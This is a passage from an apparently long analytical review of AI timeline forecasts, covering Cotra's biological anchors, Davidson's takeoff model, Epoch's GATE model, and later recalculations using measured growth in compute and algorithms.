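A simplified calculation for 2037, with each trend as a plain exponential, shows how a hypothesis contributes. By then a dollar buys about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the largest training run costs $64 billion, so a developer can afford 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The median short-horizon requirement has halved four times in twelve years, from 10³¹ to 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The developer can therefore afford slightly more than half of the short-horizon distribution, and the hypothesis adds about 10 of its 20 percentage points. The lifetime hypothesis adds most of its 5 points. The median medium-horizon requirement is still more than 600 times what the developer can afford, so that hypothesis adds only the probability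 at the low end of its distribution.

Repeating this for every year gives the whole curve. Epoch AI lists the results as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with the 10% point in 2031 and the median in 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

#### Paradigm shifts

Yudkowsky's other main objection is that AI advances through new paradigms. By the time anyone builds a transformative AI, the methods of 2020 may be as irrelevant as those of 1990 were in 2020, and a smooth yearly reduction in the compute the old methods need doesn't describe that kind of change. In the imagined dialogue that Alexander recounts, Open Philanthropy answers that the model includes a term for algorithmic progress, that anyone can change it, and that the result isn't very sensitive to it.

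The lack of sensitivity comes partly from the limits. Even if the full two orders of magnitude allowed under the short-horizon hypothesis arrived at once in 2025, its median compute requirement would become affordable in 2034 instead of 2037. The limit also rules out a discovery that makes training ten thousand times cheaper, whatever rate the user enters. Yudkowsky had that kind of discovery in mind, so the reply doesn't fully meet the objection.

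Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targets assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make about how people will develop transformative AI. In *["Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines]*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting bounds. Training one gigantic model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach. If it would work, the year it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, since researchers may find something cheaper first.

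If we accept this defence, the median is no longer a best guess, though many readers used it as one. The median works as an upper limit only if computation is the main obstacle. Data, suitable training tasks or regulation could cause delays even after a developer can pay for the chips. Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of very early dates because of unforeseen bottlenecks, and understated the chance of later ones because other routes to transformative AI would open up.

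#### Fixed trends

Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement spans more than twenty orders of magnitude, but she gives each trend as a single number. Matthew Barnett objected to this in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, as did Marius Hobbhahn in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, where he reran the model with his own inputs. Cotra had said that she spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on the trends.

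A forecaster who uses only the average growth rate gets the middle of the distribution about right but misses much of the probability on early and late dates. Under the short-horizon hypothesis, the median compute requirement is 4.4 OOMs above what a developer can afford in 2025. The three trends together close that gap at 0.37 OOMs a year, which takes 12 years. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.54, the average is still 0.37, but the gap closes in either 22 years or 8, in 2047 or 2033. The missing probability on early dates matters most to anyone deciding whether to prepare for AI in the next ten years.

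Hobbhahn later wrote that an aggressive version of the inputs matched his views best. His median for AGI became 2030 or earlier, but he remained "mostly confused" about transformative AI because he couldn't decide how its economic effects would unfold.

#### How many inputs matter

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast, despite its detail, depends on one or two parameters. The effect of horizon length alone supports much of this complaint. With all the trends at Cotra's values and an economy of $21 trillion in 2020, the median compute requirement becomes affordable in about 2037 for a short horizon, 2045 for a medium one and 2063 for a long one. A reader can get any of these dates by putting all the weight on one horizon length, without changing anything else in the report.

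The growth of supply matters about as much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted several of the inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers into the model without changing its compute requirement.

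| Input from 2025 | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Spending doubles every | 2 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Affordable by 2030 | about 8% | about 3% |
| Affordable by 2050 | about 46% | about 20% |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, which would bring the date forward, but their lower estimates of spending and hardware progress pushed it back by more. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware progress held up well, but algorithms improved about threefold a year, not the 1.2- to 1.4-fold she had assumed.

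So Nostalgebraist was largely right about how few inputs drive the result. With so few, two people with different dates can more easily check whether they disagree about horizon length or spending. Checking the model against the past is harder. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* points out that models of this type forecast only human-level AI and no intermediate steps, so they can't be tested before it arrives. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, as Alexander presents it, a defender says the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years. Yudkowsky replies that another such estimate will put AGI thirty years away when it is only two years away.

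### From the model's output to a belief

In 2020, Cotra's own beliefs were close to the model's output. She gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and no other approach to the question gave her a strong reason to depart from those numbers. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her estimates earlier for several reasons, giving 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050.

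| Reason for the change | Direction | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| Automating most AI research would be enough to count as transformative | Earlier | Milestone, and with it the model size and horizon length |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Earlier | Input: more weight on short horizons |
| A scaled-up language model deserves its own hypothesis, with a horizon of about 1 second instead of 32 | Earlier | Structure |
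| Profitable AI attracts more research money, and AI can do some of the research | Earlier | Structure |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Slightly earlier | Input: confidence that scaling would work |
| AI beat forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks | Earlier | Neither: evidence from outside the model |
| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated | Earlier | Input |
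| Data needs grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and not to its 0.8 power | Later | Input |
| Companies had found fewer valuable uses for language models than she expected | Later | Neither: evidence from outside the model |

Cotra thought the reasons for earlier dates were much stronger, the most important being her lower bar for transformative AI. She had originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that an AI able to do most of the work of AI research would change the world almost as quickly, because it would soon produce the more capable model. If people alone needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AIs that made the work ten times faster would shorten the wait to one year.

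This also changed her view of horizon length. She hadn't seen good evidence that training a model to learn like a person would take less compute than she had thought, but she had decided that the first transformative models might not need that ability. Programming offers a huge supply of examples and quick feedback, so a model that learns inefficiently could still learn to do AI research and speed it up enormously. AI could then help develop models that learn efficiently.

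The hardware correction is the easiest of the changes to convert into years. It combines three factors, 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, which multiply to about 9.4, or nearly one order of magnitude. At 0.37 orders of magnitude a year, that brings the short-horizon date forward by about two and a half years. Cotra gave the new probabilities as rough personal judgments that she expected to be volatile.

DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers could get better models from the same computation by making them smaller and training them on more data. That should bring powerful AI closer, but correcting Cotra's forecast for it makes the date later, because Cotra fixes the size of the transformative model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needs more data. As Nostalgebraist described it, transformative AI in this forecast always has to wait for a "sufficiently expensive model",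 however good the cheaper ones become. Someone who follows the output mechanically would move the date in the wrong direction, unless they have strong reasons to think that only a brain-sized model will do.

Cotra used Bayes' rule to work out how strong her new evidence and arguments must have been. Raising her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% multiplies the odds by (35 ÷ 65) ÷ (15 ÷ 85), or about 3. For 2050, the factor is only 1.5. But part of the revision came from lowering the threshold for what counts as transformative, which isn't evidence about how fast AI is improving. The move in her median from 2050 to 2040 therefore overstates how much sooner she expected the same event.

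Readers pointed out that Cotra's new median of 2040 and her 60% by 2050 imply that the yearly probability drops from almost 4% in the late 2030s to 1% in the 2040s. If 2040 passed without transformative AI, she would therefore give it only a 20% chance in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending was rising fast from a low base and couldn't continue to do so. If tens of billions of dollars hadn't produced transformative AI by the 2040s, she said, spending would rise more slowly after that, and so would the probability. One reader agreed but said that nobody could be sure the slowdown would come around 2040, and that allowing for this would smooth the curve. Cotra accepted that her numbers would probably shift if she thought about them longer.

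She also listed pressures on her judgment unrelated to computation. A large revision would make her earlier report look worse, which gave her a reason to revise too little. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and short timelines made her choice of career look better, which gave her reasons to revise too much. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have called them too early.

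## Letting AI speed up AI research: Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch's GATE

In Cotra's forecast, spending, chip prices and algorithms follow trends she fixed in advance. An AI that could do half the work of AI research wouldn't change any of them. Cotra later gave this omission as one of her reasons to expect earlier dates. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept her compute requirement but made the trends depend on how good AI has become. As AI improves, it does more of the research that improves it further, so the date depends on what AI systems well short of the milestone can do.

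Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could automate, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. A task counts if AI could do it profitably after at most a year of engineering and reorganisation, and if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. It counts even if no company has replaced anyone yet. The model defines AGI as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. That is harder to achieve than Cotra's transformative AI, so Davidson raised her median estimate of the compute required tenfold, to 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods.

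### The gap between partial and full automation

To estimate how much AI helps on the way to AGI, the model also needs a compute requirement for weaker systems. Davidson estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess for this gap is 4 OOMs, which puts 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and 100% at 10³⁶. He considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

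The evidence on the size of the gap is thin and conflicting. GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute to train than GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two improvements of that size would take AI from a fifth of language-based tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about 5 OOMs. The gap would be larger if AI can learn the first fifth of tasks with a short horizon length but needs a long one for the last tasks.

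Comparisons between people suggest a smaller gap. Studies of brain size imply that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add about 110, enough to go from managing very little paid work to excelling at nearly all of it. An AI model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, which gives a gap of 2 OOMs. But AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, gives the example of multiplying seven-digit numbers, which calculators can do but someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. A better reason for a small gap is that companies may find it hard to hand only part of a job to AI, in which case AI would take over few tasks until it could do nearly the whole job.

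With the compute needed for AGI held fixed, a wider gap lengthens the passage from 20% to 100% of tasks but makes AGI arrive earlier, because AI starts helping sooner. If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, for example, a gap of 4 OOMs means AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP. A gap of 6 OOMs means it can do so at 10³⁰ FLOP, which is reached years earlier.

### How the loop works

The core equation describes software progress:

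*S* = *S*₀ × (*R* ÷ *R*₀)^*r*

*S* is software efficiency, measured as the number of FLOP using 2020 methods that one FLOP is now worth. *R* is all the research done so far, and *S*₀ and *R*₀ are the starting values. The exponent *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Davidson uses 1.25 for software, so doubling total research makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. Returns still diminish, because each doubling of efficiency takes 74% more research than the one before.

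The figure of 1.25 has a weak basis. On the image-recognition test that Cotra also used, efficiency grew at about 52% a year while investment in researchers grew at perhaps 20%, which gives an *r* of about 2.5. Davidson halved this to get 1.25, for the same reason that Cotra had assumed a slower rate. His simulations draw values of *r* between 0.8 and 5.

Two more equations complete the loop:

research this year = human research × speed-up from automated tasks

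effective compute = *S* × physical training compute

Effective compute determines what share of research tasks AI can do, and that share determines how much research speeds up next. If AI takes over 20% of the tasks, researchers can spend all their time on the other 80%, so each remaining task gets 25% more work. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. With Davidson's best guess about how much the extra work helps, automating a share *f* of the tasks multiplies research by at most 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)³, or 1.95 when *f* is 20%.

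An invented example shows how the loop works. The number of researchers stays constant, and their field has already accumulated five years' worth of research. Physical training compute triples every year. AI can do 20% of research tasks at the start, and each further order of magnitude of effective compute adds another 20%.

In the first year, people and AI together do 1.95 years' worth of research, which raises the total from 5 to 6.95. Software becomes (6.95 ÷ 5)^1.25 = 1.51 times as efficient. Effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 1.51, or about 4.5 (0.66 OOMs), and AI can now do 33% of the tasks.

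In the second year, the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.67³, or about 3.3. Total research goes from 6.95 to 10.3, software becomes 1.63 times as efficient, and effective compute grows 4.9-fold. AI can do 47% of the tasks by the end of the year, so research begins the third year 6.7 times as fast as it would be with people alone.

Without AI, software efficiency would rise by 26% in the first year and 21% in the second, because a constant amount of new research is a smaller share of a growing total. With AI, it rises by 51% and then 63%.

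Once AI does all the research, software progress keeps accelerating even without more chips if *r* is greater than 1. Doubling total research then more than doubles efficiency, so the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling takes less time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson's range for *r* includes both possibilities.

The full model has similar feedback loops for chips and money. AI speeds up chip design, where Davidson estimates an *r* of about 5, though factories still have to make the new chips. AI also grows the economy, which allows more spending on chips. Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value once it can automate about 6% of tasks, and then increase their investment faster. Thomas Kwa later built a much simpler model of AI speeding up AI research, which has eight parameters.

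### The dates, with and without feedback

Davidson's own subject was takeoff speed, the time AI takes to go from 20% of tasks to 100%. He estimated it in several ways.

| Version | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model without AI automation | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Full model, median of 10,000 random draws | 3 |

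The random draws give a shorter time than the best-guess inputs partly because the gap can't be wide if AGI is easy to reach. For example, if AGI needs only 3 OOMs more compute than today's largest training run, the gap can't be 6 OOMs. The draws also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

The same simulations give a median date of 2043 for AGI, with a 10% chance by 2029 and an 80% chance by 2070. Davidson compares this median with 2053 for Cotra's model. His best-guess run shows that feedback explains only part of the ten-year difference. In that run, AGI arrives in 2044, compared with 2050 in Cotra's model. Help from AI systems short of AGI brings the date forward by about six years and faster growth in spending by about two, while other features of the model push it back.

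The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2040 as Davidson's original date. That figure may come from a version of his model in which developers make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer, which makes his best-guess date about five years earlier.

The compute requirement still matters at least as much as the feedback. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2033. Someone who rejects biological anchors therefore has little reason to accept either date, even if they find the rest of the model convincing.

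The model also leaves out training data and assumes that companies put AI to work as soon as it is good enough. Davidson adjusted his takeoff estimate for such omissions using his own judgment. His median stayed at three years, but he gave a 10% chance to a takeoff shorter than about four months and another 10% to one longer than twenty years.

### GATE and the decision to invest

Epoch AI, which had written the code and run the simulations for Davidson's model, put it online in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* so that readers could enter their own numbers. Epoch's own model, *GATE* (2025), keeps the link from effective compute to automated tasks but makes spending depend on the investment's expected return. Davidson had assumed how fast spending would grow before and after the world "wakes up", and called these assumptions "hacky".

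An imaginary planner runs the whole economy and divides its output among consumption, computing equipment, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as machines. The planner tries to maximize the total value of present and future consumption, with later consumption counting for less. Spending on AI reduces consumption now, but it automates more work and produces a larger economy later, which can fund still more AI.

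The planner also divides compute between training and running AI. More training compute widens the range of tasks AI can do, while more running compute increases how much work it does on them. Adjustment costs make it unprofitable to build all the chips at once. Energy supply and the heat from large-scale computing can also slow growth.

An economy run this way probably invests earlier than a real one would. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute is needed for automation and counts every benefit of research, including those a company couldn't profit from. Users can weaken these assumptions with two optional additions, one that makes investors unsure how much compute is needed and another that makes them undervalue research. Both tend to reduce investment in AI and so delay automation.

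GATE also makes users choose between two extreme assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over: either they all move to the remaining tasks, or they all leave the labour force. The choice affects growth, because the first benefit of partial automation is that more people can work on whatever AI still can't do. Like Davidson's model, GATE leaves out the supply of training data. Its list of tasks is fixed, although automation may create new ones.

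The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters. That is nine years before Davidson's median, but the difference doesn't show how much the planner contributes, because the two models also use different inputs. The same source reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move Davidson's model to the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the inputs could explain the whole difference.

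### How much partial automation helps

If AI writes the code for an experiment in a minute, but people still take a week to decide what to test and the chips then run for a month, faster coding saves very little time. Critics of feedback models expect slow tasks to hold up much of AI research in this way.

In Davidson's model, one parameter expresses how far human tasks hold up the rest. The speed-up formula in the worked example is a special case of:

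maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which gives the exponent of 3. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, extra work on the automated tasks becomes useless, and the only gain comes from people moving to the tasks that aren't automated. At zero, the speed-up has no maximum, because enough AI work on the automated tasks makes up for any shortage elsewhere. The table shows the maximum research speed-up with unlimited AI labour.

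| Research tasks automated | ρ → −∞ | ρ = −2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.4× | 1.95× |
| 50% | 2× | 2.8× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 8× | 64× |
| 90% | 10× | 32× | 1,000× |

Two people can therefore agree that AI has automated half of AI research and still disagree about whether this makes research twice or eight times as fast. In the worked example, the lowest value of ρ gives software gains of 32%, 30% and 30% in the first three years, compared with 51%, 63% and 87% at Davidson's value. At the lowest value, AI help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find, so progress stays steady. GATE also lets users set how strongly AI and human work depend on each other, so people can disagree about its date for the same reason.

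Economic history gives some support for a negative ρ. Agriculture's share of the economy shrank as machines took over its work, while the shares of education and health care, which are harder to automate, grew. If more work on automated tasks could easily make up for less work on other tasks, the hard-to-automate sectors wouldn't have become so important. But this history doesn't establish the value of ρ for AI research, and Davidson describes the evidence behind −0.5 as only weakly relevant.

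A very low ρ also mostly delays an acceleration rather than preventing it. Even in the table's most pessimistic column, research goes ten times as fast once AI does 90% of the tasks, and humans stop being a bottleneck once AI does the rest. Critics need a further reason to think that AI will be unable to do the last tasks for a long time.

Experiments are a more lasting obstacle, because automating all the thinking doesn't add any chips. The Full Takeoff Model gives physical compute a fixed share of the work in software research. In a simplified form:

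research per year = *X*^α × *W*^(1 − α)

*X* is the compute available for experiments, *W* is the work done by people and AI, and α is the weight of experiments. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses 0.3 as the corresponding weight of physical equipment in chip research. With that value, ten times as much work produces only five times as much research.

Taking experiments into account also makes it harder for software progress to keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. The condition changes from *r* > 1 to *r* × (1 − α) > 1. With Davidson's *r* of 1.25, the acceleration fails once α reaches 0.2. With his initial value of 2.5, which he then halved, it continues as long as α is below 0.6. Someone who thinks experiments account for 40% of research input would therefore expect a runaway acceleration if *r* is 2.5 and a slowdown if it is 1.25.

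The estimate of *r* may itself be too high for this purpose. Davidson compares efficiency gains with growth in investment in researchers, so he credits researchers with any gains that came from having more compute for experiments. On the other hand, he assumes that better algorithms don't ease the shortage of experiment compute. If researchers can learn the same thing from a smaller training run, the shortage is less serious than the model implies.

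The AI Futures Project accepts much of the critics' case about coding. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, further improvements in automated coding matter less and less as experiment compute runs short. But AI may also get better at choosing experiments and learning from them, which would make each experiment more useful. Lifland adds that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less compute. Past data can't show how far that would go, because no laboratory has had so much labour per chip.

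Davidson ranked the bottleneck from unautomated tasks sixth among the inputs that affect takeoff speed, behind the compute requirement, the gap, how much researchers get in each other's way, the returns to software research, and whether AI research is easier to automate than other work. The dispute also has a limited effect on the date of AGI, because even if AI gave no help at all before AGI, Davidson's best guess would move only from 2044 to about 2050.

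What happens after AGI arrives matters more. Davidson expected AI far beyond human ability within a year of AGI, even allowing for slow experiments. In one of his illustrations, by the time AGI arrives, doubling software efficiency takes 4 million researcher-years and developers can run 100 million AGIs. The AGIs would finish that work in about two weeks if they never had to wait for an experiment.

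## Old forecasts recalculated with measured compute and algorithmic trends

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how quickly spending would grow and how quickly chips and algorithms would improve. By 2025 there were several years of data, and John Crox used Epoch AI's measurements to check Davidson's guesses. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on biological anchors applied Crox's findings to Cotra's forecast as well. Effective compute had grown several times faster than Cotra or Davidson assumed. Crox's update of Davidson's model moved full automation of the economy from 2040, the date in the original online version, to about 2030.

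### Assumed and measured growth

The table compares Cotra's growth rates with the measured ones. Her rates for 2020 to 2025 follow from her forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $20 million at the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025. Calculating them also requires assuming that chips got cheaper at the same rate before 2025 as she expected afterwards.

| Yearly growth | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, from 2025 | Measured |
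|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 2.2× | 1.4× | 2.6× |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.35× |
| Length of training runs | left out | left out | no separate figure |
| Real compute | 2.9× | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 1.3× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 3.8× | 2.4× | 10.7× |

Crox's own figure for growth in real compute is higher, at four to five times a year, which makes effective compute grow about 12-fold a year. Spending and chip prices together explain only about 3.5-fold growth in real compute, so longer training runs may account for some of the rest.

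Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra and Davidson's assumed growth at 3.6-fold a year. That fits Cotra's forecast for the years before 2025, during which she expected spending to jump. Her rate after that is only 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold in Davidson's online model.

From GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, to the middle of Cotra's range of requirements is a gap of roughly 12 orders of magnitude. At the assumed and measured rates, closing it takes:

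12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, those waits end in 2042 and 2032. If growth is 3.6-fold until 2025 and 2.4-fold afterwards, the gap closes in 2049, close to Cotra's actual median.

Replacing only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress with the measured rate moves her forecast from 2049 to about 2035. Replacing only her estimate of growth in real compute moves it to about 2038. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was therefore the larger mistake, as Astral Codex Ten concludes, but the slow growth in spending she assumed after 2025 also matters a good deal.

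Cotra's spending forecast up to 2025 was much closer than the superforecasters'. She forecast $1 billion for the largest training run of 2025, and the median superforecaster forecast $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which came out early that year.

Faster growth also makes the disputed compute requirement matter less. A requirement ten times higher delays the date by nearly three years at 0.37 orders of magnitude a year, but by only one year at the measured rate. The next table shows this effect for the three horizon lengths in Cotra's report, again starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

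| Horizon length | Cotra's trends | Measured growth | Measured growth, with Cotra's limits on algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2037 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Medium | 2045 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Long | 2063 | 2035 | 2040 |

The spread between short and long horizons shrinks from 26 years to seven or nine. The last column keeps Cotra's limits on how much algorithms could ever reduce the requirement. At threefold yearly gains, algorithms reach her short-horizon limit of two orders of magnitude in about four years. Anyone who enters the measured rate in her model but keeps her limits will therefore get a date several years too late, unless they have a separate reason to think the gains will stop.

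### What moved Davidson's date

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model to get the new date of 2030. The measured trends account for only about half of the difference from the old date, though Astral Codex Ten attributes the new date to Epoch AI's numbers.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original online version | 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
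| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox got the lower requirement by working upwards from existing AI. He judged that systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and that they had taken roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, AI needs about six orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from doing 1% of the tasks to doing all of them. Starting from 2.5%, Crox estimated that full automation would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with Davidson's 10³⁶.

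The 2.5% figure is a judgment that Crox says is hard to ground in data. His best evidence came from METR's tests, in which models from that period scored about as well on research engineering as human experts given four hours. The exact percentage makes little difference, because a share of 1% would raise the requirement to 10³³ FLOP, which adds about eight months at 12-fold growth. The size of the gap matters more. Crox's conservative scenario widens it from six to eight orders of magnitude and also slows the growth of compute and algorithms, which delays full automation until about 2036.

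His central scenario gives 2027 or 2028, and the mean across his estimates is 2030. In the aggressive scenario, AI could do all tasks by the end of 2026. AI can't do all tasks, so at least one of that scenario's assumptions was too optimistic.

Crox left Davidson's *r*, the returns to software research, at 1.25. To get threefold algorithmic progress a year, he assumed that research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 ≈ 3. Inputs that grow 1.55-fold with an *r* of 2.5 would produce the same progress. The two versions give similar dates while people do most of the research, but software improves much faster in the second once AI takes over that research. A forecaster can't determine which version is right from a better measurement of algorithmic progress alone.

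### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Cotra and Davidson relied on a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six open-source models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The compute required fell 44-fold over that period, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Cotra had little other evidence. Commercial software for a class of optimization problems had doubled in speed every 13 months on fixed hardware, and an older survey of six fields suggested that the compute required halved every 13 to 36 months.

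Her decision to assume a slower rate than the study's explains only about a third of the error, because even the study's rate of 1.7-fold a year is far below threefold. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured rate can vary by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Much more was left to discover at the frontier of AI.

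Estimates for language models are closer together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three from different sources:

- Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, or improves 2.8-fold a year.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025.
- Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold a year from the falling price of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

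These figures agree more closely than one would expect, given that they measure different things. Epoch AI measured the cost of training a model, while prices mostly reflect the cost of running one. A method can greatly reduce one of these costs without affecting the other.

In a second paper from 2025, Gundlach and colleagues pointed out that some improvements, like the transformer, help more at larger scale. Anson Ho, the first author of Epoch AI's estimate, has accepted their main point about how such improvements affect his method. If researchers compare only frontier models, they credit a new design with all the compute it saves at that scale, though much of that saving appeared only because developers bought more chips.

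Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to show how large the effect might be. A company trains its 2025 model on 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model on 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. But suppose the company also tries the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result. With compute held at the 2025 level, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient.

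The 3.3 figure is appropriate for forecasts in which compute keeps growing, and 2.5 for asking whether AI could keep improving its own software without more chips. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice, but with these numbers *r* falls by about a quarter. That would lower his 2023 value from 1.25 to 0.95, just too low for software progress to keep accelerating.

This also means algorithmic progress isn't independent of growth in compute, although most models multiply the two as if it were. If companies can't afford larger training runs, they will also stop getting the part of algorithmic progress that comes from scale.

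### Data, reinforcement learning and compute at run time

Better training data also reduces the compute a model needs, and researchers usually count the saving as algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and model design. They trained small models using different combinations of public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better designs improved it 3.7-fold.

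If those gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the usual figure of threefold a year, perhaps because the experiment used about ten million times less compute than the largest training runs. Patel and Han think many improvements in model design matter mainly because they make huge training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, since a large model has room to learn from almost everything.

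Patel and Han's result makes future algorithmic progress harder to predict. Developers can gain only so much from filtering the internet, and Patel and Han didn't test whether text written by AI can replace new human text. But AI researchers could automate data selection early, because they can train a small model on each candidate dataset and see which one does best.

A forecaster who measures only pretraining can also miss progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting rewards for success. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

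Models like o3 also work through a problem at length before answering, so the same trained model can give better answers when users pay for more compute at run time. Cotra's method estimates how much training compute would be enough for a transformative model, and that amount may now depend on how much compute people are willing to use when running it.

Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability when reasoning models arrived. Reinforcement learning and run-time compute both increased over the same few months, so the data can't separate their effects. On the fourth measure, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and progress did not speed up. The rate of progress therefore depends partly on whether developers have trained their models for the kind of task being tested.

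### How long compute can keep growing

The recalculated dates assume that compute continues to grow at recent rates. Epoch AI currently puts that growth at fivefold a year for frontier language models. At that rate, a training run would go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP in a little over four years.

Crox expects electricity to become a serious obstacle at about 10²⁹ FLOP. He puts the limits from chip production and training data at around 10³⁰, and the limit from communication within data centres at around 10³¹. These figures are rough. Developers can ease the power shortage by spreading a training run over several sites, but even at the slower 3.6-fold rate, real compute would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in about 2031. Dates after 2031 in the columns for measured growth therefore depend on developers getting past the electricity limit.

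Money may also run short at about the same time. Crox estimates that after 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train its next models, and about as much again to run them. He doubts that investors would pay close to a trillion dollars unless AGI seemed very near. In his central scenario, compute growth therefore slows from about fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s.

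The cost of a single training run is a poor guide to when this limit applies. The $400 million OpenAI spent on GPT-4.5 was about 6% of the $7 billion it spent on compute in 2024. A company could devote more of its budget to one run, which would let the largest runs grow faster than total spending for a while. But it also has to pay for its other computing, so its total spending could become unaffordable while the largest run still looks cheap.

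If investors stopped paying for new chip factories, the existing ones would keep producing chips, so the total stock of compute would grow by roughly the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. If real compute stayed constant, threefold algorithmic progress per year would close a gap of one order of magnitude in 2.1 years, compared with about one year at the measured combined rate for compute and algorithms. It would take longer if part of that progress depends on scale.

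### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

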